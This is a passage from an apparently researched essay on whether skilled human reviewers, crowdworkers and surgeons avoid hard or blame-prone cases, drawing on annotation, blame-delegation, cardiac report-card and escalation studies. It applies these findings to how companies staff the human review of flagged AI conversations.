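Castañón and colleagues had trouble with a task of this kind, which paid workers $5 to lean a phone against an upstairs window, go outside and act out a scene such as loading groceries into a car. The job took 15 to 20 minutes and paid much better than most tasks on the platform, but the researchers concluded that workers saw it as risky. They collected about 50 videos in the first week. After people on worker forums confirmed that the researchers were acting in good faith, the number rose to hundreds a week. Some of the increase may have come from the forum posts making more people aware of the task, rather than from trust.

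In *The Expertise Involved in Deciding which HITs are Worth Doing*, Hanrahan, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared experienced and new workers using screenshots of 50 real tasks. The 30 experts held a "Masters" qualification that Amazon gave to elite workers, and the 47 novices had completed fewer than 500 tasks. Three experts and three novices rated each task for fairness and said whether they would accept it.

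Experts and novices largely agreed about tasks that the worker community considered fair, but experts judged the unfair ones much more harshly. One survey paid 8 cents for 55 questions. A novice gave it the highest possible fairness rating because it was easy to understand, while an expert calculated that it could pay as little as 16 cents an hour and gave it the lowest. Experts mentioned hourly earnings in 55 of their 150 judgments, while novices mentioned them in 7. Experts also noticed signs that a client might reject good work, such as a threat of rejection in bold type.

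This is fairly close to the full avoidance hypothesis, since the experts would turn down bad tasks that the novices would accept, but the tasks were bad mainly because they paid too little, and some were very easy. Novices worried more about difficulty, mentioning whether they could complete the task successfully in 46 of their judgments, while experts mentioned it once. The experts probably avoid a hard task when its pay doesn't cover the extra time, much as the remote radiologists passed over scans that paid poorly for the effort.

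Workers gave these opinions about screenshots, and they might act differently when good tasks were scarce. The Masters qualification is also only a rough sign of skill. One worker in Huang and colleagues' survey said that Amazon had not issued it since 2019, so it may have excluded many good workers who joined later.

Huang and colleagues also asked about distressing material, which matters more for content moderation. They had about 150 usable responses from workers with approval rates of at least 97%. When asked what kinds of questions made them decide not to complete a task, 23.7% chose offensive content and 19.1% chose questions about mental health. About a fifth also admitted answering questions about offensive content untruthfully. That may be worse than refusing, because a client can see an unfinished task but may not notice a false answer. Huang and colleagues did not report whether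 more accurate workers were more likely to refuse.

### Skipping individual items

Refusing a task is different from skipping a hard item within it, and many workers leave before they reach any hard item. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on using crowdworkers to detect misinformation, describes a task that 334 workers accepted and 188 of them abandoned, 115 before judging the first statement. Those 115 may have disliked the instructions or the pay, but they did not judge the easy statements and leave the hard ones.

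When annotators can skip individual items, they skip the hard ones more often. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) used data from ten annotators who each saw the same 2,999 consumer complaints and could decline to classify any of them. The paper measured difficulty by how uncertain a classifier was about each complaint. Annotators skipped 2.8% of the easiest tenth and 17.3% of the hardest tenth. Individual annotators answered between about 75% and 97% of the complaints.

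This is direct evidence that people avoid hard items, but not that skilled people avoid them most. To show that, the researchers would have had to compare how often each annotator skipped items with how accurate their answers were. They instead replaced the annotators' answers with the benchmark's labels to study missing answers separately from wrong ones.

Heavy skipping can also be a personal habit. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examined three research assistants' emotion labels for 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One assistant labeled only 184 passages. On those, the other two agreed more than usual, scoring 0.49 instead of 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The third may have been choosing the clearer passages, but Öhman and colleagues could not tell.

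They also looked at GoEmotions, a larger dataset whose raters could mark a text as "very unclear". Some raters never used this option, while one used it for about 12.6% of their texts. A rater who never uses it may be unusually capable or may just be guessing.

Researchers who build datasets still let annotators skip tasks. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgments about AI answers, were told to flag tasks that might be invalid, such as those requiring fluency in another language, and didn't have to rate them further. In *PolERo* (2026), a dataset about how Romanian politicians evade questions, annotators could tag faulty items, and the researchers removed those with certain tags from the released data.

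It is sensible to let raters skip garbled text, but if they can also skip items that are merely difficult, the hard items will disappear from the data instead of going to less skilled people. A classifier trained on the rest would have few hard examples to learn from. Forbidding skips, as one rule did for raters of Google's Gemini model, keeps the items but makes people guess. It is better to allow skips, record them, and send the skipped items to someone more qualified.

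### Making hard tasks less risky

Clients can also reduce what workers lose when they fail. McInnis and colleagues suggest returning rejected work for correction, so that a worker who makes an honest mistake loses some time but keeps the pay and a clean record. They also suggest ending a task as soon as a worker fails a check, so the worker can withdraw without a rejection. This is easier for simple checks than for hard cases, where the client may not know the right answer either.

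Hata and colleagues suggest being more lenient with workers who have proved reliable. In their records of past work, a worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when every worker was assumed to be average. A short trial could therefore identify good workers, and the client could then stop threatening them with rejection. However, the trial should include hard cases, because a worker who is accurate on routine cases may not be accurate on hard ones.

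Another remedy is to adjust scores for difficulty. *CleanPatrick* (2025) applied a model called GLAD, which estimates each worker's ability and each item's difficulty together, to 496,377 votes that 933 medical crowdworkers cast on images. In the model's usual form, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−ability × easiness)). A worker with an ability of 2 would be right 98% of the time on items with an easiness of 2, but only 62% of the time on items with an easiness of 0.25. A worker with an ability of 1 who did only the easier items would be right 88% of the time. If the stronger worker did mostly harder items, raw scores would rank the weaker worker higher, which the model can correct.

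CleanPatrick used these estimates to combine votes, not to decide who got work. Using them as a reputation score would require several people to judge each item, which costs more than having one person do it. The model also learns mostly from agreement, so if an expert is right about a hard case and everyone else is wrong, it may lower its estimate of the expert's ability. That would discourage the kind of judgment a company needs from its experts.

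*Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2016) describes a reputation system designed to encourage clients to rate workers more honestly. The workers a client rates highly get the first chance at that client's next tasks, so a client who rates too generously will get more bad work. In an experiment, 35 clients each gave 21 ratings. Those using Boomerang gave the top rating 8.7 times on average, compared with 15.2 times under an ordinary rating system. Their ratings also matched their private opinions of the workers more closely.

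Boomerang also shows workers how often each client rejects work from people with similar ratings. A skilled worker is then less likely to avoid a client who mainly rejects careless work. Gaikwad and colleagues tested whether workers use such information by giving clients random rejection rates and letting 40 workers pick tasks for 15 minutes. Three-quarters of the 180 completed tasks came from clients with rejection rates of 3% or less. Because the rates were random, this is good evidence that workers avoid clients when they can see a higher risk of rejection. The experiment did not separate hard tasks from easy ones.

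Two features of Boomerang could make avoidance worse. It gives more weight to recent ratings, which helps workers recover from early mistakes but removes some of the protection of a long record. It also offers a task to lower-rated workers once higher-rated ones slow down, so if the best workers avoid a hard task, it will go to the others, as the avoidance hypothesis predicts. Gaikwad and colleagues did not report whether this happened.

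Some projects prevent task avoidance by not letting annotators choose their tasks. The *PLLuM* project (2025), which developed a family of Polish language models, used both its own annotators and outside contractors. It assigned every prompt on a controversial, toxic or adversarial topic to annotators from NASK, a Polish research institute, who had extra training in ethics and safety. These annotators could not leave the prompts they disliked to the contractors. Like other assignment rules, this works only for prompts that someone recognizes as sensitive in advance.

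## Avoiding cases that could bring blame

A reviewer may not want a case, even one that is quick to review and well paid, because a mistake could lead to a reprimand, a news story or the loss of a job. Contentious cases often take longer too, so fear of blame is easy to confuse with reluctance to do extra work, but the two call for different remedies. A company can compensate reviewers for effort by paying for their time, but a public mistake may harm a reviewer far more than the pay for a single case could offset.

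### When blame outweighs the reward

In the simplest model, a reviewer avoids a case if

chance of error × cost of blame > reward.

The reward is what the reviewer gains by taking the case, including pay and credit, minus the effort. Crowdworkers worried about their approval rates follow much the same rule, but the reviewer's concern is professional reputation rather than a rating.

In the earlier 100-case example, the expert errs on 15% of hard cases and the novice on 40%. If the reward is worth 1 to each of them, the expert avoids a hard case when the harm from being blamed for an error exceeds 6.7, and the novice when it exceeds 2.5. The expert is more reluctant than the novice only if blame harms the expert over 2.67 times as much (0.40 ÷ 0.15). The full avoidance hypothesis, in which the expert refuses and the novice accepts, holds only if the harm from blame is above 6.7 for the expert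 and below 2.5 for the novice.

It isn't clear that experts have much more to lose than contractors. A well-known specialist has a reputation to protect, but may also keep their job after a mistake that would get a contractor dismissed.

The ratio also depends on the case. If both reviewers err 40% of the time because the chat log lacks the necessary information, the expert is more reluctant than the novice to take the case if blame hurts the expert even slightly more. Fear of blame should therefore keep experts away mainly from cases that nobody can judge well, where their absence does the least harm.

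Accuracy protects reviewers from blame only if people blame them solely for errors. *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) reports an experiment in which an agent chose between a lottery and a safe payment on behalf of another person, who then decided how much money the agent should get. People blamed agents for the lottery's outcome whichever option the agents had chosen, although the agents could not control that outcome. On a contentious case, where half the audience will be angry whatever the decision, an expert may face as much blame as a novice. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a dangerous conversation, however, usually escapes blame because nobody finds out.

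Wikipedia's administrators, volunteers who can block users and lock pages, are likely to be especially sensitive to blame. They earn nothing for enforcing the rules on an article about a war or an election, and they may make enemies, so the model predicts that few of them will do it. Wikipedia logs administrators' actions publicly, so a researcher could count who acts in contentious topics, but published measurements are hard to find. If the count were low, the other administrators might be avoiding blame or might just prefer different work, so the researcher would also need to compare the two groups' experience.

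### Delegating to escape blame

Laboratory experiments show that people hand over decisions to avoid blame, and that doing so works. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points fairly (5 each) or unfairly (9 each for the first and second players, 1 each for the other two). The first player could also leave the choice to the second, who had the same financial interest and could not refuse. In some sessions, one of the two remaining players could then pay a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

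When nobody could punish, 17% of first players delegated. When punishment was possible, 56% did. Each figure comes from about 35 first players, but the difference is too large to be a likely result of chance. The punishments show why delegating was attractive:

| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from first player | Average points taken from second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
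| First player delegated and second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player delegated to a die, which produced it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Even delegating to a die shifted some of the blame, though less than delegating to a person. Delegating to the second player also earned the first player the most points, 5.93 on average, compared with about 4.8 for making either choice directly. When other students played ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five. The players who lost out did not punish delegation more harshly as they gained experience.

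Delegating a decision seems to reduce blame even when the delegate has no choice. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* describes experiments in which people read about legislators handing decisions to government agencies. Participants blamed the legislators less even when the agency was powerless to change the outcome. A manager whose rules leave front-line reviewers nothing to decide might similarly escape some of the blame for the results.

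Bartling and Fischbacher's second player was no more or less skilled than the first, so their experiment doesn't show whom a worried expert would choose to delegate to. Mary Steffel and two colleagues examined this question. In one experiment, described in Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, participants imagined booking a hotel for themselves or their boss, and could leave the choice to an office manager. They were more likely to do so when booking for the boss, especially if the only options were two-star hotels. Across the experiments, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice for someone else as one for themselves (Steffel, 2016, *With great power, comes great responsibility*). They showed no similar tendency to delay the decision or flip a coin. Doctors who avoided effort often left patients or scans waiting,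 so fear of blame may move more cases between people and create less of a backlog.

Participants generally preferred to delegate to experts. But when all the options were bad, they delegated to anyone who could take responsibility, even someone with no relevant expertise. They avoided delegating to people of lower status, even when those people would be officially responsible, because they expected to be blamed anyway.

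This counts against the avoidance hypothesis, since it suggests that experts would pass risky cases to colleagues or bosses rather than down to front-line reviewers. They may be right that they would still be blamed for cases they passed down. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's chief executive was the one who apologized. However, an expert who skips a case in a shared queue hasn't delegated it to anyone, and may not feel responsible for what the next reviewer does. Steffel's participants were also only imagining most of these situations, with no career at stake.

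People delegate only partly to avoid blame from others. In another version of the hotel experiment, participants delegated less if the boss would not know who had made the booking, but still more than when they were booking for themselves. In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams report eight further experiments in which people delegated difficult choices because they expected to regret choosing wrongly, regardless of whether the decision was important or the other person had expertise. Some reviewers would probably still avoid hard cases even if their company never punished honest mistakes.

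### The effect of raw scores

A company can make reviewers fear blame by publishing or rewarding raw accuracy. In the 100-case example, an expert who takes all the hard cases ranks below a novice who takes none. Each hard case that the expert swaps for a routine one lowers the expert's error rate by 0.26 percentage points. Swapping all ten would cut the rate from 4.6% to 2.0%, and swapping just three would bring it below the novice's 4.0%.

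But the novice has an even stronger reason to avoid the hard cases. A novice who took the 10 hard cases and 40 routine ones would err on 11.2% of them. Refusing the hard cases would lower the novice's error rate by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the expert. Judging reviewers by raw scores therefore discourages everyone from taking hard cases, especially the least skilled.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) makes a similar argument about doctors. If good and bad surgeons get similar results with fairly healthy patients and differ mainly on very sick ones, a bad surgeon can pass for a good one by operating only on the healthier ones. The best surgeons have less reason to turn sick patients away.

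### Heart surgeons with published death rates

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. New York released figures for hospitals in December 1990 and for individual surgeons from 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but surgeons did not necessarily trust the adjustment.

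Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons about the reports. Of the surgeons, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. The reports did not grade the cardiologists, so they had less reason to emphasize the harm than surgeons who dislike public scores.

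The surgeons may have overestimated how much a bad score would hurt them. In the same survey, 87% of cardiologists said the reports had little or no influence on their referrals. *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (Brown, Epstein and Schneider, 2013) mentions a 1996 survey in New York that also found little effect. In the blame model, avoidance depends on the harm the reviewer expects, so a scorecard can cause avoidance even if hardly anyone uses it.

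Another survey, of New York surgeons, better separates the effect of blame from the effects of effort and medical risk. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a research review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), describes the survey's comparison of a high-risk bypass patient with an equally high-risk patient who had a torn aorta. The state published results for bypass surgery but not for aortic repair. Sixty-six percent of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. Their answers show only what they expected to do, so hospital records are needed to see how patients fared.

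Dranove and colleagues used those records for elderly patients throughout the United States from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in states that had no such reports. They measured illness by how much hospital care each patient had needed in the previous year. After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less sick relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients as a whole did not become healthier, which suggests that surgeons had become more selective.

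Bypass operations on heart attack patients became more common, but all of the increase was among the healthier ones. Patients who had been in the hospital during the previous year were no more likely to get a bypass, and less likely to get angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery from inside. The share of these patients who returned to the hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and the share who returned with another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%.

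The sick patients did not generally end up with less skilled surgeons. Dranove and colleagues used teaching hospitals as a rough sign of quality. Bypass patients at these hospitals were about as sick as before, while those at other hospitals were more than a tenth less sick than before. Teaching hospitals also treated sicker heart attack patients than before. Some patients apparently left the state. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) cites a 1996 study by Omoigui and colleagues, which found that a larger percentage of high-risk bypass patients were leaving New York for surgery after the reports began. Such transfers usually go to large, specialized hospitals.

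These results support the idea that skilled professionals avoid cases that could damage their reputation, but contradict the idea that those cases go to less skilled people. Some patients seem to have moved to better hospitals, while others went without surgery or waited longer for it. A surgeon can decline to operate and leave the patient on medication. Reviewers can avoid cases in a similar way if their company lets them close conversations unread.

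Cutler and colleagues found another way that weaker providers can end up with a larger share of hard cases. They followed New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first identified a hospital as having an unusually high death rate, the hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or 10% of the average hospital's volume. Only healthier patients left, while the number of high-risk patients did not change, so the hospital's share of hard cases could rise without any skilled provider refusing one. If clients of an unreliable review contractor moved only their routine work elsewhere, the contractor would likewise be left with a harder mix.

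The same hospitals' risk-adjusted death rate had averaged 3.82% before the warning, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first year. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since the state picks out hospitals after unusually bad results and their next results are likely to be better anyway. But bad publicity probably made some of them work harder to improve.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the reports did. A Duke University study of national Medicare data, covered in California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, found no sign that access to bypass surgery had declined in New York. Leivaditis and colleagues cite a fall in the state's risk-adjusted death rate from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. However, Cutler and colleagues mention another study that found the decline between 1990 and 1992 was not significantly different from the one in Massachusetts, which had no public reports.

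Dranove and colleagues attribute the falling death rate to selection. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, fewer of their patients die even if the surgery itself gets no better. Like some earlier researchers, they found a drop in deaths when they looked only at people who had bypass surgery. They found the harm only when they followed everyone who had a heart attack, including those who had no surgery. A company that measures accuracy only on the cases its reviewers decided could miss harm in the same way.

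### Building a reputation on hard cases

Concern for reputation can also attract people to difficult tasks. *The Hidden Perils of Career Concerns in R&D Organizations* (Siemsen, 2008) models employees who choose how to approach a task and want to impress a boss. The boss sees how difficult the approach was and whether it succeeded, but not how capable the employee is. Highly capable employees prefer a moderately difficult approach, because success at something easy proves little. Less capable employees prefer a very difficult one, because almost anyone would fail at it, so failure reveals little about their ability.

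The error rates in the 100-case example show how this might work for reviewers. Suppose a manager thinks a reviewer is equally likely to be the expert or the novice, watches them judge a hard case, and later learns whether they were right. By Bayes' rule, a correct judgment raises the manager's probability that the reviewer is the expert from 50% to 59%, and a mistake lowers it to 27%. Since the expert is right on 85% of hard cases, taking one raises this probability to 54% on average, while a routine case would leave it barely above 50%. If the novice takes the hard case, the probability falls to 46% on average, so only the expert should volunteer for it.

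This depends on the manager noticing success. If the manager hears about a hard case only when it goes wrong, the probability stays at 50% after a correct judgment but still falls to 27% after a mistake. The expert can then expect an average of 47%, and is better off with routine work. Oversight of AI is probably like this, since a reviewer who correctly identifies a dangerous user may prevent an attack that nobody ever hears about. A surgeon's successes are easier to see because the patient recovers.

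Siemsen's less capable employees are a worrying complication. Weak reviewers may seek out nearly impossible cases if they realize that nobody will blame them for failing. Less skilled people would then decide some of the hardest cases, even if no expert had avoided them. This would do little damage if the cases were truly impossible, but more if they only looked impossible to the manager.

Katok and Siemsen (2011), in *Why Genius Leads to Adversity*, tested the theory with 192 participants. Some played employees, whom the researchers labeled more or less capable, and chose between an easier option and a harder one. Others played managers who decided on promotions. The employees tended to choose the harder option to improve their reputations. A bonus for success made the less capable employees choose it less often but had no effect on the highly capable ones. The experiment involved no real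 task, and the managers knew each kind of employee's odds of success, which someone supervising reviewers of flagged conversations would have to guess. The options also represented ways of doing a task, and reviewers choosing between cases might behave differently.

### Adjusting scores for difficulty

The obvious remedy for unfair scores is to adjust them. New York uses a medical record covering roughly 40 conditions to predict each bypass patient's chance of dying. It can then compare a hospital's actual death rate with the rate expected for its mix of patients.

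A company could do the same for reviewers. Suppose its benchmarks are the average of the expert's and novice's error rates, 3% for routine cases and 27.5% for hard ones. The expert with 10 hard cases would be expected to make 3.95 errors but makes only 2.3, a ratio of actual to expected errors of 0.58. The novice with 50 routine cases would be expected to make 1.5 errors but makes 2, a ratio of 1.33. The adjusted scores correctly rank the expert first.

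But the company has to know which cases were hard. Suppose it recognizes only some of the expert's ten hard cases and counts the rest as routine, with the benchmarks unchanged. If it recognizes just one, the expert still ranks above the novice. But an expert who took only routine cases would have a ratio of 0.67, so the expert would do better to keep avoiding hard cases unless the company recognized at least eight of the ten. An adjustment can therefore rank reviewers correctly and still leave experts with a reason to avoid hard cases.

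Surgeons, too, can often see signs of risk that are missing from the state's data, so they can improve their scores by turning away patients who are sicker than the data show. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* warns that if a model underestimates the danger in high-risk cases, the cardiologists who accept them will wrongly appear to perform badly. It cites an analysis by British heart surgeons, who found that a widely used risk model predicted deaths poorly in emergency surgery, where accurate risk adjustment would matter a great deal.

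Even a perfect adjustment leaves some results to chance. An expert who errs on 15% of hard cases will get four or more out of ten wrong about 5% of the time, and will then look no better than the average novice. Dranove and colleagues point out that a cautious surgeon may refuse sick patients because one unlucky year at the bottom of the rankings can hurt more than a lucky year helps. Companies can reduce the problem by waiting for more cases before they judge anyone.

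Organizations that score reviewers can also leave the riskiest cases out of the scores. Leivaditis and colleagues report that some jurisdictions stopped counting heart attack patients who were in cardiogenic shock, when the heart cannot pump enough blood. Doctors then became less reluctant to treat high-risk patients, though some may still go untreated. If a company did the same for people who review AI, nobody would track errors on the most important cases, so it should at least keep a private record of those errors.

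### Removing the choice or sharing the blame

Many courts assign cases to judges at random, so neither the judge nor the parties can choose who hears a case. If a company assigned cases this way, its reviewers could not leave contentious ones for someone else. Random assignment would also make raw scores fairer, because over time all reviewers would get a similar mix of cases.

Random assignment ignores skill, which is a disadvantage. In the 100-case example, it gives each reviewer five hard cases on average. That is better than giving them all to the novice, but the expected loss is still about three-quarters higher than when the expert takes them all. It would make more sense to identify the hard cases as well as possible and assign them at random among the experts.

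Reviewers can also avoid risk after they accept a case. Heart attack patients generally stay at the hospital where they first arrive, so hospitals had little opportunity to turn them away. But the sicker ones in New York and Pennsylvania got fewer angioplasties after the reports began. A reviewer assigned a frightening conversation can similarly choose the outcome that is easiest to defend, such as escalating it unnecessarily. A company that assigns cases at random should also check what reviewers do with them.

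Another option is for two people to sign each risky decision. If they share the blame equally and the reward per person stays the same, the expert in the blame model accepts a hard case until the total penalty from blame reaches 13.3, up from 6.7. But sharing blame can make people careless. Bartling and Fischbacher cite an earlier experiment in which delegation led to more selfish outcomes, because the person delegating felt less responsible and the delegate felt they were only following orders. Two reviewers could each assume that the other had read the conversation properly. Recording separate judgments before they confer would reduce this risk.

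Surgeons tend to like collective responsibility. *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* reports a survey in which 89% of trainees favored publishing death rates for hospitals, but only 23% favored publishing them for individual surgeons. Only 44 trainees replied, 17% of those asked. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* cites another questionnaire, in which 90% of heart and chest surgeons wanted individual results collected but not made public. Surgeons have an obvious interest in not being named, but private feedback still seems a reasonable compromise for human reviewers of AI, because it lets them learn from mistakes without public embarrassment.

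It's unclear whether collective scores reduce avoidance. New York named only hospitals at first and added surgeons later. Dranove and colleagues estimated that the severity of bypass patients' illness fell by 5.3% when they dated the start of the reports' effect to 1993, after the state had begun naming surgeons, and by 3.9% when they dated it to 1991. The larger decline would fit a stronger reaction to individual scores, but the two estimates are too close to settle the question.

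Anonymity is the simplest protection, and many content moderators are already anonymous to the public. Steffel's hotel experiment suggests that anonymity would make people less inclined to pass decisions to others but would not stop them completely. Managers still know who made each decision, so reviewers may fear them more than the public. Hiding names from managers too would deny experts the credit for good work that might otherwise attract them to hard cases. A company could instead keep reviewers' names from the public and have managers look at a random sample of hard cases, including those that went well.

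## How front-line reviewers decide what reaches specialists

A company can give its hardest cases to experts only if somebody first recognizes that those cases are hard. In most review pipelines this job falls to front-line reviewers, who settle the cases they can and escalate the others. The usual defense of this arrangement is that expertise is expensive and most cases don't need it. The economist Luis Garicano formalized this argument in 2000 with a model of a knowledge hierarchy, in which workers deal with common problems and pass unusual ones up to people who know more. In this model hard cases reach the more knowledgeable people, which is the opposite of what the avoidance hypothesis predicts.

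Escalation works well when people can tell that they have failed, as when a mechanic can't start an engine and asks for help. But a reviewer who mistakes a coded threat for a joke will close the case without noticing anything wrong. Front-line reviewers, the least specialized people in the pipeline, therefore have to recognize which cases need a specialist.

### Hard cases that never go up

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 cases are hard, and that front-line reviewers escalate 60% of the hard cases and 3% of the rest. Specialists receive about 41 cases, of which 12 are hard, and front-line reviewers settle the other 8 hard cases themselves. If a heavy workload halves the share of hard cases they escalate, 14 stay at the bottom:

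| | Cases reaching specialists | Hard cases among them | Hard cases settled below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal workload | 41 | 12 (29%) | 8 |
| Escalation of hard cases halved | 35 | 6 (17%) | 14 |

The specialists might welcome the change because it shortens their queue. Even with a normal workload, about seven in ten of the cases they receive are easy, so they may complain that front-line reviewers escalate too much. They never see the evidence against that complaint, which is the 8 hard cases that were not escalated.

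In the earlier 100-case example, specialists got 15% of hard cases wrong and front-line reviewers got 40% wrong. At those rates, the pipeline would get 5 of the 20 hard cases wrong on average with a normal workload, and 6.5 when escalation halves. It would get 3 wrong if specialists saw all 20, and 8 if they saw none.

These averages assume that the hard cases reviewers keep are as difficult for them as the ones they escalate. If reviewers know their own limits, the 12 cases they escalate will include all 8 they would have got wrong, and the only mistakes left will be the specialists' own, about 2. If those 8 cases look easy instead, reviewers will keep them and get every one wrong. The specialists will then add almost 2 mistakes on cases the front line would have judged correctly, bringing the total to almost 10, which is worse than having no specialists. A company therefore needs to know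 how often its reviewers are wrong about the hard cases they keep, as well as how many they escalate.

### Pay and referral targets

Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, modeled a worker who diagnoses a customer's problem and then either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The more complex the problem, the less likely this gatekeeper is to succeed. In a simplified version, a referral costs the company the specialist's time. An attempt costs the gatekeeper's time, and if it fails, the company has to pay for the specialist anyway, on top of any damage from the failure. The gatekeeper should therefore try if

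chance of success > (cost of attempt + damage from failure) ÷ (cost of specialist + damage from failure).

If an attempt costs $1, a specialist costs $10 and a failure does $5 of damage, the gatekeeper should attempt any problem they have more than a 40% chance of solving. If a failure does $90 of damage, that threshold rises to 91%. The ideal referral rate is the share of problems below the threshold, so it rises with the harm from mistakes and falls as the gatekeeper's ability improves.

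Only the gatekeeper knows how complex each problem is and how good they are at solving it, so the company can't simply impose the rule and has to influence the decision through pay. Shumsky and Pinker found that bonuses based only on referral rates do not always produce the best result, and that the company may also need to pay for the number of customers served. If some gatekeepers are more capable than others, the company can offer two contracts and let each person choose, or write a single contract that leads both more and less capable gatekeepers to decide well.

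A referral rate also doesn't show which cases were escalated. A reviewer who escalated 41 of the 1,000 cases at random would meet the same target as the reviewers in the example, but would escalate fewer than one hard case on average instead of 12.

When a front-line reviewer wrongly dismisses a flagged conversation, it usually stays closed, whereas a customer whose problem remains unsolved will probably call customer service again. A company that intends to pay reviewers for correct decisions may end up paying them for closed cases. A reviewer can then earn more by closing a hard case quickly than by explaining to a specialist why it is hard.

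Targets can change behavior a lot. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes an American bank whose call center workers could transfer difficult requests to experts. Some workers transferred 3.8% of calls about access to online banking, and others as many as 36.9%. In April 2018 the bank introduced a scorecard that influenced bonuses and shifts. It encouraged workers to transfer long problems quickly and discouraged them from transferring short ones. The median transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after. The comparison has no control group, and the rates don't show whether workers cut unnecessary transfers or useful ones. If front-line reviewers reduced their escalation of hard cases in the same proportion, about 8 of the 20 would reach specialists instead of 12.

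Hathaway and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants earned a bonus for every request they resolved. Some also paid a penalty for every transfer. Those participants transferred fewer requests, and the drop was larger than the money at stake could explain. A company that penalizes unnecessary escalation may therefore discourage more escalation than it intends, including some that it needs.

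Another option is to let software decide which cases go to specialists. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper, models the trade-off between using software and relying on people. People notice clues missing from the data, but their employer can't verify those clues, so they can also refer cases for reasons of their own. When the clues add little, software does better if people's decisions are biased by more than the standard deviation of what the clues reveal. Software that screens cases before people see them reduces missed referrals but not unnecessary ones. That would suit AI oversight fairly well, since a missed referral is usually the more dangerous mistake.

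### Busy midwives and crowded emergency departments

The two best studies of workload found that busy gatekeepers refer more cases, the reverse of what happens in the 1,000-case example. *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2016) examined 16,355 births over five years at a large British teaching hospital. Midwives and mothers decided together whether to call in a doctor for an intervention such as a cesarean section. The midwives earned fixed salaries, so they had no financial reason to prefer either choice.

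The researchers classed births as complex if the hospital had induced labor and as simple if labor had begun on its own. They compared very quiet periods (0.39 patients per midwife) with very busy ones (1.90). In the busy periods, complex cases were 14.2% more likely to end in a doctor-led delivery, while mothers with simple cases were 28.8% less likely to get an epidural, a form of pain relief that takes a lot of staff time. Midwives seem to have coped by passing complex cases to doctors and doing less for everyone else. The same increase among reviewers would send almost 14 of the 20 hard cases to specialists. However, a midwife can read in a patient's notes that labor was induced, whereas nobody tells a reviewer which conversations are hard.

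Emergency doctors have to work this out for themselves, since chest pain may be trivial or fatal. In *Gatekeeping under Congestion*, Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2017) used data from more than 350,000 visits to study how these doctors decide whether to admit patients or send them home. They counted an admission as avoidable if the patient left within 24 hours with no recorded treatment, and a discharge as wrongful if the patient came back within a week and needed admission. When crowding rose by one standard deviation, avoidable admissions rose by 7.7% and wrongful discharges fell by 3.3%, though the evidence for the fall is weak. Doctors apparently regarded sending a sick patient home as the worse mistake, so they admitted more of the doubtful cases when they had less time to be sure.

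Escalating a case is safer for patients than guessing, but it overloads specialists at the worst moment. If busy reviewers escalated 6% of easy cases instead of 3%, specialists would receive 71 cases instead of 41. Both totals would include the same 12 hard cases.

The hospital partly remedied this by letting doctors who couldn't decide send a patient to a separate unit, where a senior emergency doctor had up to 24 hours to decide. After adjusting for which patients went there, the researchers estimated that the unit cut avoidable admissions by 16.5% and wrongful discharges by 13.8%. It also did more good than the same staff and beds would have done in the main department. A company could similarly let front-line reviewers mark a case as unresolved and pass it to somebody with more time, without having to argue that it is serious.

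Overloaded moderators may not behave like midwives or doctors, though, because a hospital referral reduces the referrer's workload, while a moderator may find it quicker to close a case than to escalate it. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes outsourced moderators who review hundreds of items a day for low pay, and whose employers expect each decision within seconds. Under those conditions, the halving in the 1,000-case example seems quite possible, but it is still an assumption.

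### Rules that only internal teams may apply

A front-line moderator who recognizes a hard case may still lack the authority to decide it correctly. Only Meta's specialized teams can apply some of its rules, such as its ban on violent threats against law enforcement officials, because those rules depend on context. The same teams can make exceptions for newsworthy posts and for posts that break a rule's wording but not its purpose. An outsourced moderator may understand that a violent video is important news and still be unable to grant the exception.

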